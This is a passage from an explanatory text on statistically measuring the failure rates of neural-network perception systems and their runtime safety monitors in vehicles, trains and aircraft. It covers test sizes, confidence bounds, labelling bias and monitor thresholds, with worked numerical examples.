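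Whole encounters can also depend on each other. A hundred encounters at one crossing on one rainy evening share the same street lamps and wet road. The drone tests had this problem because each set of 288 runs used 24 maps, with 12 starting points on each. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* gives a 95% upper bound of 1.04% on the collision probability, and notes that this bound treats the runs as independent, even though 12 runs share each map. In the worst case, all 12 runs on a map would succeed or fail together, which would leave only 24 independent results and raise the bound to 11.7%.

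A fair test also uses demands that played no part in training the network or in choosing between versions of it. If a developer tries twenty versions on the same 1,000 encounters and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck.

Someone then has to establish the right answer for every demand. This is easy in a simulator, which records where it placed each pedestrian. For real recordings, people usually have to look through the images. They cannot check only the network's detections, because the most important failures are the pedestrians it did not detect. Butler and Finelli noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

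### From a count to a bound

If the network handles every test demand correctly, its observed failure rate is zero. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could be.

If the true failure rate is p and the demands are independent, the network gets any one demand right with probability 1 − p and gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants n to be large enough that a network with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

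(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n must be about 3/p. To claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 demands without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of demands rises to about 4,600.

The same calculation works for rates per hour, with hours of operation in place of demands. The last column below assumes one car that drives day and night and meets ten pedestrians an hour.

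| Claimed network failure rate | Failure-free testing needed (95% confidence) | Time for one car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | 300,000 demands | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

"95% confidence" describes the test. It means that a network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. A network that is better than this may still be likely to fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74% chance.

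If the network fails once, the developer can still support the same claim with a longer test of about 4,740 demands. The developer has to plan for this in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good enough will sometimes pass a bad network by luck.

When failures are common, the developer can estimate the rate itself and add a margin. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, plan such a test for a network that looks for obstacles on railway tracks. They calculate that estimating its error probability to within 0.001, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 370,000 labelled images. The standard sample-size formula for a proportion gives nearly the same number. With an expected error rate of 4%, which they consider acceptable for one network in a larger system, a confidence factor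 of 3.09 and a margin of 0.001, it gives 0.04 × 0.96 × 3.09² / 0.001², or about 367,000.

Peleska and colleagues criticize this test because it is hard to show that randomly chosen images are representative when nobody has checked which parts of the network they exercise. They propose a second test, which divides the possible images into classes so that the network treats all images in a class alike. The tester then draws images until every class has come up at least once. This is the "coupon collector's problem", named after the question of how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of coupons.

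The worked example has 330 classes of error and needs about 53,000 images on average to reach them all. To be safe, it uses five batches of 90,000 images, 450,000 in total. If none of these images reveals a new class, any remaining class is taken to appear in at most about 1 in 100,000 images. The zero-failure bound gives a similar answer, since 3/450,000 is about 1 in 150,000. The numbers of classes and errors are fictitious because no public set of real railway obstacles existed at the time, so the example illustrates how much data the method needs but doesn't measure the quality of any network.

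A test of this size can measure an error rate of a few percent precisely, but such a rate is far above a typical safety target. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a single image classifier would not yet have an error probability below 2%. For their train, they assume an error probability of 4% and about two demands a day, so the classifier alone would miss an obstacle about once every 300 hours. Their target for the whole system is one miss in ten million hours, which they reach by combining several detectors that they assume fail independently.

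### Rates too small to test

Researchers worked out the limits of this kind of testing long before anyone tried to certify neural networks. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

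Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug as it appears, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. For one program, the trend reached the target after 23 bugs. But because each bug is rarer than the last, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is only about 50%. By the same formula, an assessor who wants to be 99% sure of no failure in the next 1,000 hours needs to have already seen 99,000 hours without one.

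Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Such a drive tests the whole car, including its brakes and monitor. Any change to the software could mean starting the test again.

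Simulation speeds up testing, but the simulator has to get the frequency and appearance of extremely rare situations right. At ten encounters an hour, one failure in a billion hours is one failure in ten billion encounters, so the test needs 30 billion simulated encounters. If each takes a second, 1,000 computers could finish in about a year. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of encounter that makes up one in a hundred million and always causes the network to fail, the true failure rate is a hundred times the claimed one, and extra runs would not reveal the error.

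These results rule out direct testing for extreme claims, but not for all claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In Butler and Finelli's figures, the testing time depends greatly on how often the system receives an input. If it receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing even to their target would take only 1.3 years. Direct testing can easily check a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 pedestrian encounters.

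### Methods that need less data

Several methods are meant to support a stronger claim from the same number of tests, but each relies on an extra assumption, and the claim is no more reliable than that assumption.

**Reweighting by operational profile.** A developer can test rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the developer tests the network from the earlier day-and-night example on 10,000 day encounters and 10,000 night encounters. The raw failure rate is 3%, but weighting the results for a car with a tenth of its encounters at night gives a rate of 1%. This method estimates the night rate much better than a random sample of 20,000 encounters, which would contain only about 2,000 at night.

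Reweighting assumes that the weights are right and that the test encounters within each group are typical of that group. If all the night tests took place on well-lit streets, a correct weight for "night" will not fix the result. Reweighting also cannot account for untested conditions, because they have no measured failure rate.

**Conservative Bayesian inference.** A Bayesian assessor starts with a "prior", their belief before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual method needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that standard choices, such as treating all rates as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90%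 sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate of at most p = 1 in 1,000. The assessor is confident to degree θ that the rate is at most ε = 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, all of this belief sits exactly at ε, and the rest sits just above p, where the claim is false but the network is still fairly likely to pass. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

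θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 90%, about 830 failure-free demands raise the confidence to 95%, compared with 3,000 for the ordinary bound. If θ is 70%, it takes about 2,330. If θ is 50%, it takes about 3,270, so the prior saves nothing. (The comparison is loose, because Bayesian confidence is a degree of belief in the claim, while the ordinary kind describes how often a test would mislead.)

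The saving therefore comes from the assessor's initial belief, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on how the developer built, trained and verified the network. It is hard to see how this evidence could justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a pedestrian detector. For example, a proof that small changes in brightness do not affect the output is little evidence that the network will detect unusual pedestrians. The published formulas also assume that demands are independent and that the operational profile is constant. Zhao and colleagues think dependence between demands matters little when failures are very rare, but they call for further study.

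In robustness testing, a developer tests each sampled image along with many slightly altered copies of it, with more noise or a small shift in colour. Sometimes a proof can cover all changes up to a certain size. The developer estimates how often the network fails on inputs near each image and weights the results by the operational profile.

This method can expose weaknesses that testing a single image would miss. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises one of two similar vehicles on a level crossing as an obstacle but misses the other. They recommend looking for such pairs before the main statistical test, because finding too many errors later would mean retraining the network and repeating the test. But the method measures the failure rate in use only if the altered copies keep the same correct answer and the neighbourhoods together cover what the camera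 will see. Adding noisy versions of one photograph does not extend that coverage to other pedestrians or poses.

A network usually performs better on the data used to develop it than on new data, and a statistical generalisation bound is an upper limit on the difference. Some bounds are calculated from the network's mathematical complexity, and others from its results on separate data. All of them assume that the data and the future inputs come from the same probability distribution.

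Dalla Corte turns such a bound into a safety margin. If a failure would have "major" effects, the network may exceed its error threshold on at most 5% of inputs. The rate on the test data must be below 5% by a margin ε, chosen so that the probability of the true rate exceeding the test rate by more than ε is at most 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest such bounds, gives a margin of one percentage point for about 50,000 independent samples, so the test rate would have to be below 4%.

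A general bound such as Hoeffding's inequality is practical for failure rates of a few percent but needs far more samples than necessary for small ones, because a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples. A margin of 1 in 10,000 needs about 500 million. At the same confidence level, the zero-failure bound supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 after about 92,000 demands without a failure.

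Günther and Liggesmeyer's method estimates the failure rate from how far each score lies from the decision boundary, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. In their simulation, the upper estimate fell from 12.3% with 150 test points to 7.9% with 300. Counting the classifier's 16 errors on the 300 points, with no assumption about the scores, gives an upper bound of about 8.0% at 95% confidence, so the assumption gained almost nothing in this case. It could help more when a test contains few or no errors, but the estimate would then depend on the extreme end of the bell curve, where there are hardly any data to check it.

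### Labelling errors

A developer cannot measure a failure rate much smaller than the error rate of the labels. Suppose the network misses two pedestrians in a thousand, and the labellers overlook one of those two. The test then counts the network's miss of that pedestrian as correct, so the measured failure rate is half the true one. The network and the labellers are likely to miss some of the same people, since dark or partly hidden figures are hard for both to detect.

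Labelling mistakes in the other direction raise the measured failure rate. If a labeller marks a statue as a pedestrian, the test counts a failure when the network correctly ignores it. A developer who rechecks only the recorded failures will correct these mistakes but not the labels that missed a pedestrian, so the final failure rate will be too low. The check is fairer if a second person also relabels a random sample of the recorded successes, ideally with the help of another sensor such as lidar.

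People disagree about how to label some images, such as a blurred shape that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues count such disagreements as part of the "Bayes error", the error that would remain with the best possible classifier. Further training cannot remove this error, but better data collection can reduce it. For a safety claim, the cautious choice is to count a disputed demand as a failure unless the network's answer would be safe under either label.

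### Changes in the operational profile after release

New kinds of traffic, such as electric scooters, can make a measured failure rate out of date. Suppose a network misses 0.5% of ordinary pedestrians and 10% of people on scooters. If scooters grow from 1% of encounters at release to 10% two years later, the network's failure rate rises from about 0.6% to about 1.5%. The developer's confidence bound doesn't account for this change, because it covers only random sampling error.

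If the developer has kept separate results for each group, they can update the network's failure rate by keeping the old rate for each group and changing only the weight given to it. To do this, the developer needs to keep recording how often each kind of demand occurs after release. A new kind of demand, such as a delivery robot on the pavement, needs new tests.

Dalla Corte's separate limits for the conditions in which a network does worst are also useful here. Where failures would have major effects, the exceedance rate can be at most 7.5% in such a condition, compared with about 5% overall. If the rate is higher, the developer has to improve the network or remove the condition from the operational design domain. But a limit that is reasonable for a rare condition may be unacceptable if the condition becomes common.

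Zhao and colleagues describe putting a system into service with restrictions and relaxing them as evidence from operation grows. A car, for example, might at first drive only by day. Night driving would have a different operational profile, so a year of daytime driving without failure would provide little evidence about failures at night. Retraining causes a similar problem because a different network handled the earlier failure-free demands. Strictly, the count of failure-free demands restarts from zero unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one on every kind of demand that matters.

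## How is the failure rate of the monitor measured?

A developer measures a monitor's two failure rates, for missed failures and for false alarms, by running it with its network on labelled demands. Before the test, the developer has to decide what the monitor should catch and fix its alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure because correct outputs are plentiful. The missed-failure rate is much harder to measure because the only evidence about it comes from the network's failures, which are rare in a good network.

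The developer should count whole demands here too, rather than single frames. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of frames would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of encounters that last 50 frames, if its errors were independent from frame to frame.

### What the monitor is supposed to catch

Dario and colleagues distinguish three targets, which they illustrate with their runway network:

- **Conditions outside the operational design domain.** The aircraft is outside the approach cone in which the network is meant to work.
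- **Out-of-distribution inputs.** The aircraft is in the right place, but the image is unlike the training images, for example because of fog or sensor noise.
- **Inputs that this particular network gets wrong.** Dario and colleagues call these "out of model scope". The image may look perfectly ordinary.

A monitor can be very good at detecting one kind of problem and bad at detecting another. The monitor that checks the approach cone compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits, so it is nearly perfect at detecting when the aircraft is outside the cone. But when it flagged about a fifth of the ordinary test images, the network had answered more than three quarters of the flagged images correctly, and the flags caught only 23% of the network's errors.

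Detection coverage is defined in terms of the network's errors, so a developer who claims it has to test the monitor against those errors. A monitor described as detecting "out of model scope" inputs has not necessarily been tested this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term for an input that does not activate the internal features on which the network's predictions normally depend. Missing features are a plausible warning sign, but how many errors they reveal has to be measured separately.

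### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor stand-in for errors

Many researchers score monitors on out-of-distribution inputs because such a test is easy to build. They mix the network's usual test images with images from another dataset and count how many of the added images the monitor flags, which doesn't require running the network. This test is a good substitute for measuring whether the monitor catches the network's errors only if the network is right on familiar images and wrong on unfamiliar ones.

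In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption with image classifiers. They paired each of three standard datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, some were brighter, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and some were deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

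Even the perfect detector missed errors, because the networks also got familiar images wrong. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It did worse on altered images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 94% of the original images correctly and still got 80% right after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every error.

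The ranking of real monitors also changed when Guérin and colleagues scored six of them on unfamiliar images instead of on the network's errors. The monitor that clearly caught the largest share of the errors did not stand out on unfamiliar images.

A perfect out-of-distribution detector could catch a far smaller share of a network's errors in service than in these tests, because unfamiliar images are usually much rarer in service. Suppose a network gets 7% of familiar images wrong and every image of a new kind of object wrong. If half of the test images show new kinds of object, the perfect detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% of images show them, as might happen on the road, it catches 13%.

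These detectors may also be testing for something other than unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of them rely on a classifier trained only on familiar data. They test whether an image produces unusual internal values or an unconfident answer in that classifier, and an unfamiliar image may do neither.

An alternative is to train the monitor on the network's own mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They compared their monitor with three standard out-of-distribution monitors, setting each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that their monitor accepted, but only between 65% and 66% in the images that the standard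 monitors accepted, so the standard monitors barely helped.

The new monitor's advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar images. Across six sets that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in images the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in images accepted by the best of the three standard monitors. Training a monitor on past mistakes seems to help mainly when future mistakes are similar.

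A monitor trained on errors also needs the right labels. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, added haze and blur to pictures of traffic signs and measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each combination. They gave all pictures with the same combination one label: "normal operation" if the classifier got more than 70% of them right, "reduced speed" if it got between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it got less than 40%. A monitor could reproduce these labels perfectly and still, in some conditions, accept a set of answers of which nearly 30% are wrong, because the labels describe the haze and blur and not the individual picture.

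### Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors calculate a score for each output and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more correct outputs.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) shows how large the trade-off for high coverage can be. The paper's monitor checks a network that finds road users in lidar data, using simple statistics of the network's internal values over four consecutive frames. The network fails on a frame if it misses at least one road user in a corridor that reaches 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. It failed on 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

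| Network failures caught | Correct frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

To catch 95% of the failures, this monitor would have to reject three quarters of the frames the network handled correctly. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe it as a lightweight additional warning signal rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A freight train that can stop safely at any time can accept many more false alarms than a car on a motorway.

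### Why ranking metrics are not failure rates

Research papers often summarise a monitor in one number that does not depend on a threshold. The usual number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots detection coverage against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

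AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks failures above correct outputs, but two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different false alarm rates when set to catch the same share of failures. Suppose monitor A gives 80% of the network's failures a higher score than any correct output, and cannot distinguish the other 20% from correct outputs. Monitor B gives 80% of the correct outputs a lower score than any failure, and cannot distinguish the other 20% from failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. To catch 99% of the failures, monitor A has to flag 95% of the correct outputs, while monitor B has to flag only about 20%.

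A second common metric is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is 76% for the lidar monitor. It is closer to what a developer needs, because it refers to one point on the curve. But researchers usually find that point by looking at the test results and choosing the threshold that happens to catch 95% of the failures. A developer has to choose the threshold before the system enters service, and the same threshold may catch 85% or 98% of the failures there. (Some papers report the reverse, the share of failures caught when the monitor accepts 95% of the correct outputs, so the two are easy to confuse.)

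With its threshold fixed at 0.5, the lidar monitor caught 66% of the failures and flagged 37% of the correct frames. An otherwise identical version that used only one frame at a time had a lower AUROC, 0.686 against 0.704, yet it caught 74% of the failures at the same threshold, with more false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues also trained their monitor three times from different random starting points. The AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across these runs, while the detection coverage at the fixed threshold had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points.

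Choosing a good threshold is hard when the developer does not know what will go wrong. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, new kinds of object and attacks. The thresholds worked best when the data used to set them included examples of the threat that the monitor would face. Adding examples of other threats didn't make up for leaving these out. In 116 of 864 trials, a standard formula for picking the threshold set it so low that the monitor rejected every image.

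As Dang and colleagues note, these results cast doubt on evaluations that set the threshold with data resembling the test data. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of demands, freezing it, and then counting misses and false alarms on a fresh set. Only those counts give failure rates for the monitor that will be in the car. If the developer adjusts the threshold afterwards, the monitor needs another test.

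### The 2019 evaluation framework

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues proposed a standard way to compare monitors, because most researchers were testing their own monitor on their own scenario with their own metric. The framework used four combinations of datasets, arranged in six test cases:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Characters from many alphabets |
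| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs from a set with 200 kinds |
| Simulated motorway in sunshine | The same motorway in fog |
| Simulated motorway in sunshine | City streets |
| Real driving in dry daylight | Driving at night |
| Real driving in dry daylight | Driving in rain |

It used seven metrics. Two were AUROC and the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are justified) against the share of unfamiliar images caught. Three more were the share of unfamiliar images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, the precision when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images, and the share of unfamiliar images it misses when it flags 95% of familiar ones. The last two were the acceptance rate at which the network regains its original accuracy and the acceptance rate at which no unfamiliar image gets through.

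Henriksson and colleagues tested two monitors on three of the six cases. One used the network's confidence to separate the two sets of photographs. Its AUROC was fairly high, at 0.857, but it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate. It would have had to reject 77% of all the images to restore the network's original accuracy of 91.9%. A perfect monitor would have rejected only the 50% that were unfamiliar.

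The other monitor, a separate network that learned what motorway images look like, had a perfect AUROC of 1 on both fog and city streets. But when the scores were plotted, city streets were much closer to the motorway images than fog was, so they were the harder case. Henriksson and colleagues used this to argue against relying on a single metric.

Some of the other metrics were no more informative here. One was the share of images the monitor could accept without accepting an unfamiliar one, which was 50% in the fog test and 62% in the city test. Familiar images also made up 50% of the fog test and 62% of the city test, so the difference came entirely from the mix of images and doesn't show that the monitor performed better on city streets.

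A larger weakness is that the framework counts every unfamiliar image as an error. The motorway tests included no driving network, so their perfect scores don't measure how many of a network's errors the monitor would catch. Even in the photograph test, some of the "unfamiliar" pictures showed animals and vehicles of kinds the network had been trained to recognise.

The same group compared more monitors, again for driving, in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). Other researchers moved towards counting the network's own errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommended, and towards measuring the network and monitor together, as Dario and colleagues did in 2026 with safety gain and residual hazard. The framework's requirement for shared test cases and several metrics is still sensible, but its out-of-distribution scores cannot serve as failure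 rates in a safety case.

### Late alarms, failed fallbacks and silent faults

A table of flagged and accepted outputs counts every flagged failure as a success for the monitor, even if the alarm came too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the monitor raises its alarm half a second before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the brakes respond at once, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

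*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) sets aside a "reaction period" just before each dangerous event in a driving simulator and counts a miss if the monitor has not raised the alarm before that period begins. A developer can do the same by working out how much time the fallback needs and counting any alarm that leaves less time as a missed failure.

Earlier alarms are harder to make accurate. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained a version of the lidar monitor to predict failures two and a half seconds ahead, its false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 83% to 87%. Monitors that gather evidence over time involve a similar trade-off between prompt detection and unnecessary alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) examines thresholds that change during a run to balance the two.

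Even a timely alarm does not help if the fallback fails. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a human driver can be dangerous when the driver must react quickly, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They also cite evidence that tests on recorded data give more optimistic results than simulations of the whole system, which revealed safety violations that the tests on recorded data missed.

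A simulation can leave things out too. In Guerin and colleagues' pedestrian simulation, the car stopped instantly, from one frame to the next. With realistic braking, the monitor would probably have prevented even fewer collisions.

In the earlier example of 100,000 demands, the monitor flagged 900 of the network's 1,000 failures. Suppose 30 of those alarms came too late and the fallback failed after another 20. The system then dealt safely with 850 failures, and the number of dangerous demands rises from 100 to 150. It is best to record late alarms as misses and failed fallbacks under a separate rate, because a faster monitor can reduce late alarms but can't fix a faulty fallback, such as a brake.

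The monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken monitor looks the same as a working one that has detected no problem. Its program may freeze, its camera feed may stall, or the wire that carries the alarm may break.

The proof-test calculation for hardware works for silent faults in the monitor, though not for a network's blind spots. If silent faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a technician checks the monitor every 1,000 hours, the monitor is out of action about 0.5% of the time on average. A monitor that caught 99% of failures in the laboratory would then catch about 98.5% in service.

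More frequent checks reduce the loss. The system can regularly feed the monitor a stored example that it should flag and confirm that the alarm reaches the brakes. A long run of demands without a flag may also mean the monitor has failed. The monitor in the example flags 2.88% of demands, mostly by mistake, so a working one would have only about a 0.3% chance of flagging nothing in 200 independent demands.

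### How many network failures a test needs

Only demands on which the network fails provide information about the monitor's detection coverage. The zero-failure bound from the network's test therefore applies with network failures in place of demands. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, the developer needs 299 independent network failures, and the monitor has to catch all of them (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 473 independent network failures with no other misses.

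The number of demands needed to produce these failures depends on the network:

| Claimed detection coverage (95% confidence) | Network failures needed, all caught | Average demands if the network fails on 1 in 100 | Average demands if the network fails on 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |

Measuring a monitor's failure rate takes longer when the network it supervises fails less often. A car that encounters ten pedestrians an hour would need about four months of non-stop driving to collect 299 failures from a network that fails once in 100 encounters, and 3.4 years if the network fails once in 1,000.

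Published tests often contain very few failures. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluates monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. Its main test set has 91 safe cases and 9 unsafe ones. A simple rule based on following distance flagged 4 of the 9, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 79% for its true detection rate. For a monitor that flagged 6 of the 9, the interval is 30% to 93%, so the test provides little evidence that either is better.

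A large number of failed frames can also be misleading. The 918 failures in the lidar test come from at most 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, so the number of independent failures is far below 918.

Developers can collect failures faster by testing in conditions that make the network fail, such as fog, glare or a damaged lens. But a monitor may catch some kinds of failure much more easily than others. The image-statistics monitor of Dario and colleagues caught 20% of the runway network's errors on ordinary images. When the images were moderately out of focus, it caught all the errors, but it did so by rejecting every image. Under a moderate "frosted glass" blur, it caught only 16%. A developer who collected failures mainly from unfocused images would greatly overestimate the share of errors this monitor catches in other conditions.

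One solution is to measure coverage separately in each condition and reweight the results, as in the network's test. But the weights must match each condition's share of the network's failures, which may differ from its share of the car's encounters. In the earlier day-and-night example, only 10% of encounters are at night, but they account for 55% of the network's failures. If the monitor catches 95% of failures by day and 60% at night, its overall coverage is about 76%. Weighting by encounters would give 91.5% and understate the missed-failure rate by a factor of almost three.

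### A worked example: 29 of 31 failures caught

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitoring method called FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checks that, while a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the network detects them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 challenging ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

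The network broke the rule in 31 of the challenging runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate, but they give no interval for the detection rate.

The same method, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, can supply one. The lower limit is the coverage at which a monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching 29 or more of 31 failures, and the upper limit is the coverage at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 29 or fewer. The interval runs from about 79% to 99%. The missed-failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 21%, so the test cannot support even a claim of 90% coverage.

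The interval accounts only for chance and is valid only if the 31 failures are typical of those the car would meet. Yang and Wang designed the challenging scenarios to expose known weaknesses of neural networks, so the mix of failures on real roads could be quite different. The false-alarm result is similarly limited because it comes from the ordinary runs. False alarms are probably more likely in rain or glare, including in the 69 challenging runs where the network kept to the rule.

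In both missed cases, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification, not a monitor failure, because no rule covered it. For a safety claim, both cases have to count as misses, since the car would have driven on either way.

A proposed new rule forbids the network from labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule, but a car on the road cannot, because it has no access to the objects' true labels. The monitor would need indirect evidence, such as movement by the "statue". Even if a new rule caught both cases, the developer could not report 31 out of 31, having used those failures to design the rule, and would have to test the new version on new failures.

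### What field data leave out

Cars in service can produce far more failures than any test. Checking every output takes too much work, so a developer may review only those that the monitor flagged. FAME's feedback loop, for example, records the violations its monitor detects and sends them to the engineers.

These records are useful for improving the network, but they cannot show how many failures the monitor missed. In the example of 100,000 demands, a team that reviews all 2,880 flagged outputs will find 900 real failures and 1,980 false alarms, but none of the 100 misses, because the monitor accepted them. The detection coverage will appear to be 100% instead of 90%, and the network failure rate 0.9% instead of 1%. A monitor that caught only half of the failures would also appear to catch all of them. Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias, which arises when only patients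 who test positive have their diagnosis checked.

To correct the bias, the developer also has to review a random sample of the accepted outputs. This takes a lot of work because only about one accepted output in 970 is a miss. A sample of 1,000 has a 36% chance of containing no misses, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. From ten misses, the developer would estimate 97 among all 97,120 accepted outputs and a coverage of about 90%. Because of sampling error, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

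The developer can review outputs more efficiently by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among outputs whose scores fell just short of the alarm threshold. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every accepted output had some known chance of selection and the developer weights the results accordingly. Accident reports, sudden braking by a human driver and disagreements with another sensor can also reveal misses. The developer can use these sources to show that the missed-failure rate is higher than previously thought, but not that it is low, because some misses leave no such trace.

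## Why report the two rates separately?

Two systems can have the same residual failure rate and still depend on their monitors to very different degrees. The residual rate also doesn't measure how often the monitor rejects correct outputs. If a developer reports the network failure rate, detection coverage and false-alarm rate from the same test, readers can calculate the residual rate and the rest of the four-outcome table.

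### Three systems compared

Call the system from the earlier 100,000-demand example System A. Its network fails 1,000 times and its monitor catches 900 of those failures. System B has a better network, which fails only 200 times, but its monitor catches only 100 of those failures. System C has the same network as System A and a monitor that flags every output. (All the numbers are invented, and Systems A and B both have a false-alarm rate of 2%.)

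| Per 100,000 demands | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network failures | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures the monitor catches | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Undetected failures | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct outputs the monitor flags | 1,980 | 1,996 | 99,000 |
| Outputs the monitor accepts | 97,120 | 97,904 | 0 |
| Undetected failures without the monitor | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

Systems A and B both have a residual failure rate of 0.1%. If the monitor stops working, the failure rate rises to 1% for System A but only 0.2% for System B. System C has a residual failure rate of zero only because its car never drives.

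No single figure can describe all these differences. The rates of the four possible outcomes of a demand add up to 100%, so it takes three numbers to specify them.

### What separate rates are useful for

Separate rates help a developer decide which part to improve. Raising detection coverage by one percentage point prevents ten undetected failures per 100,000 demands in System A but only two in System B. But System B's monitor may be easier to improve, because it misses half of the failures, while System A's misses only one in ten.

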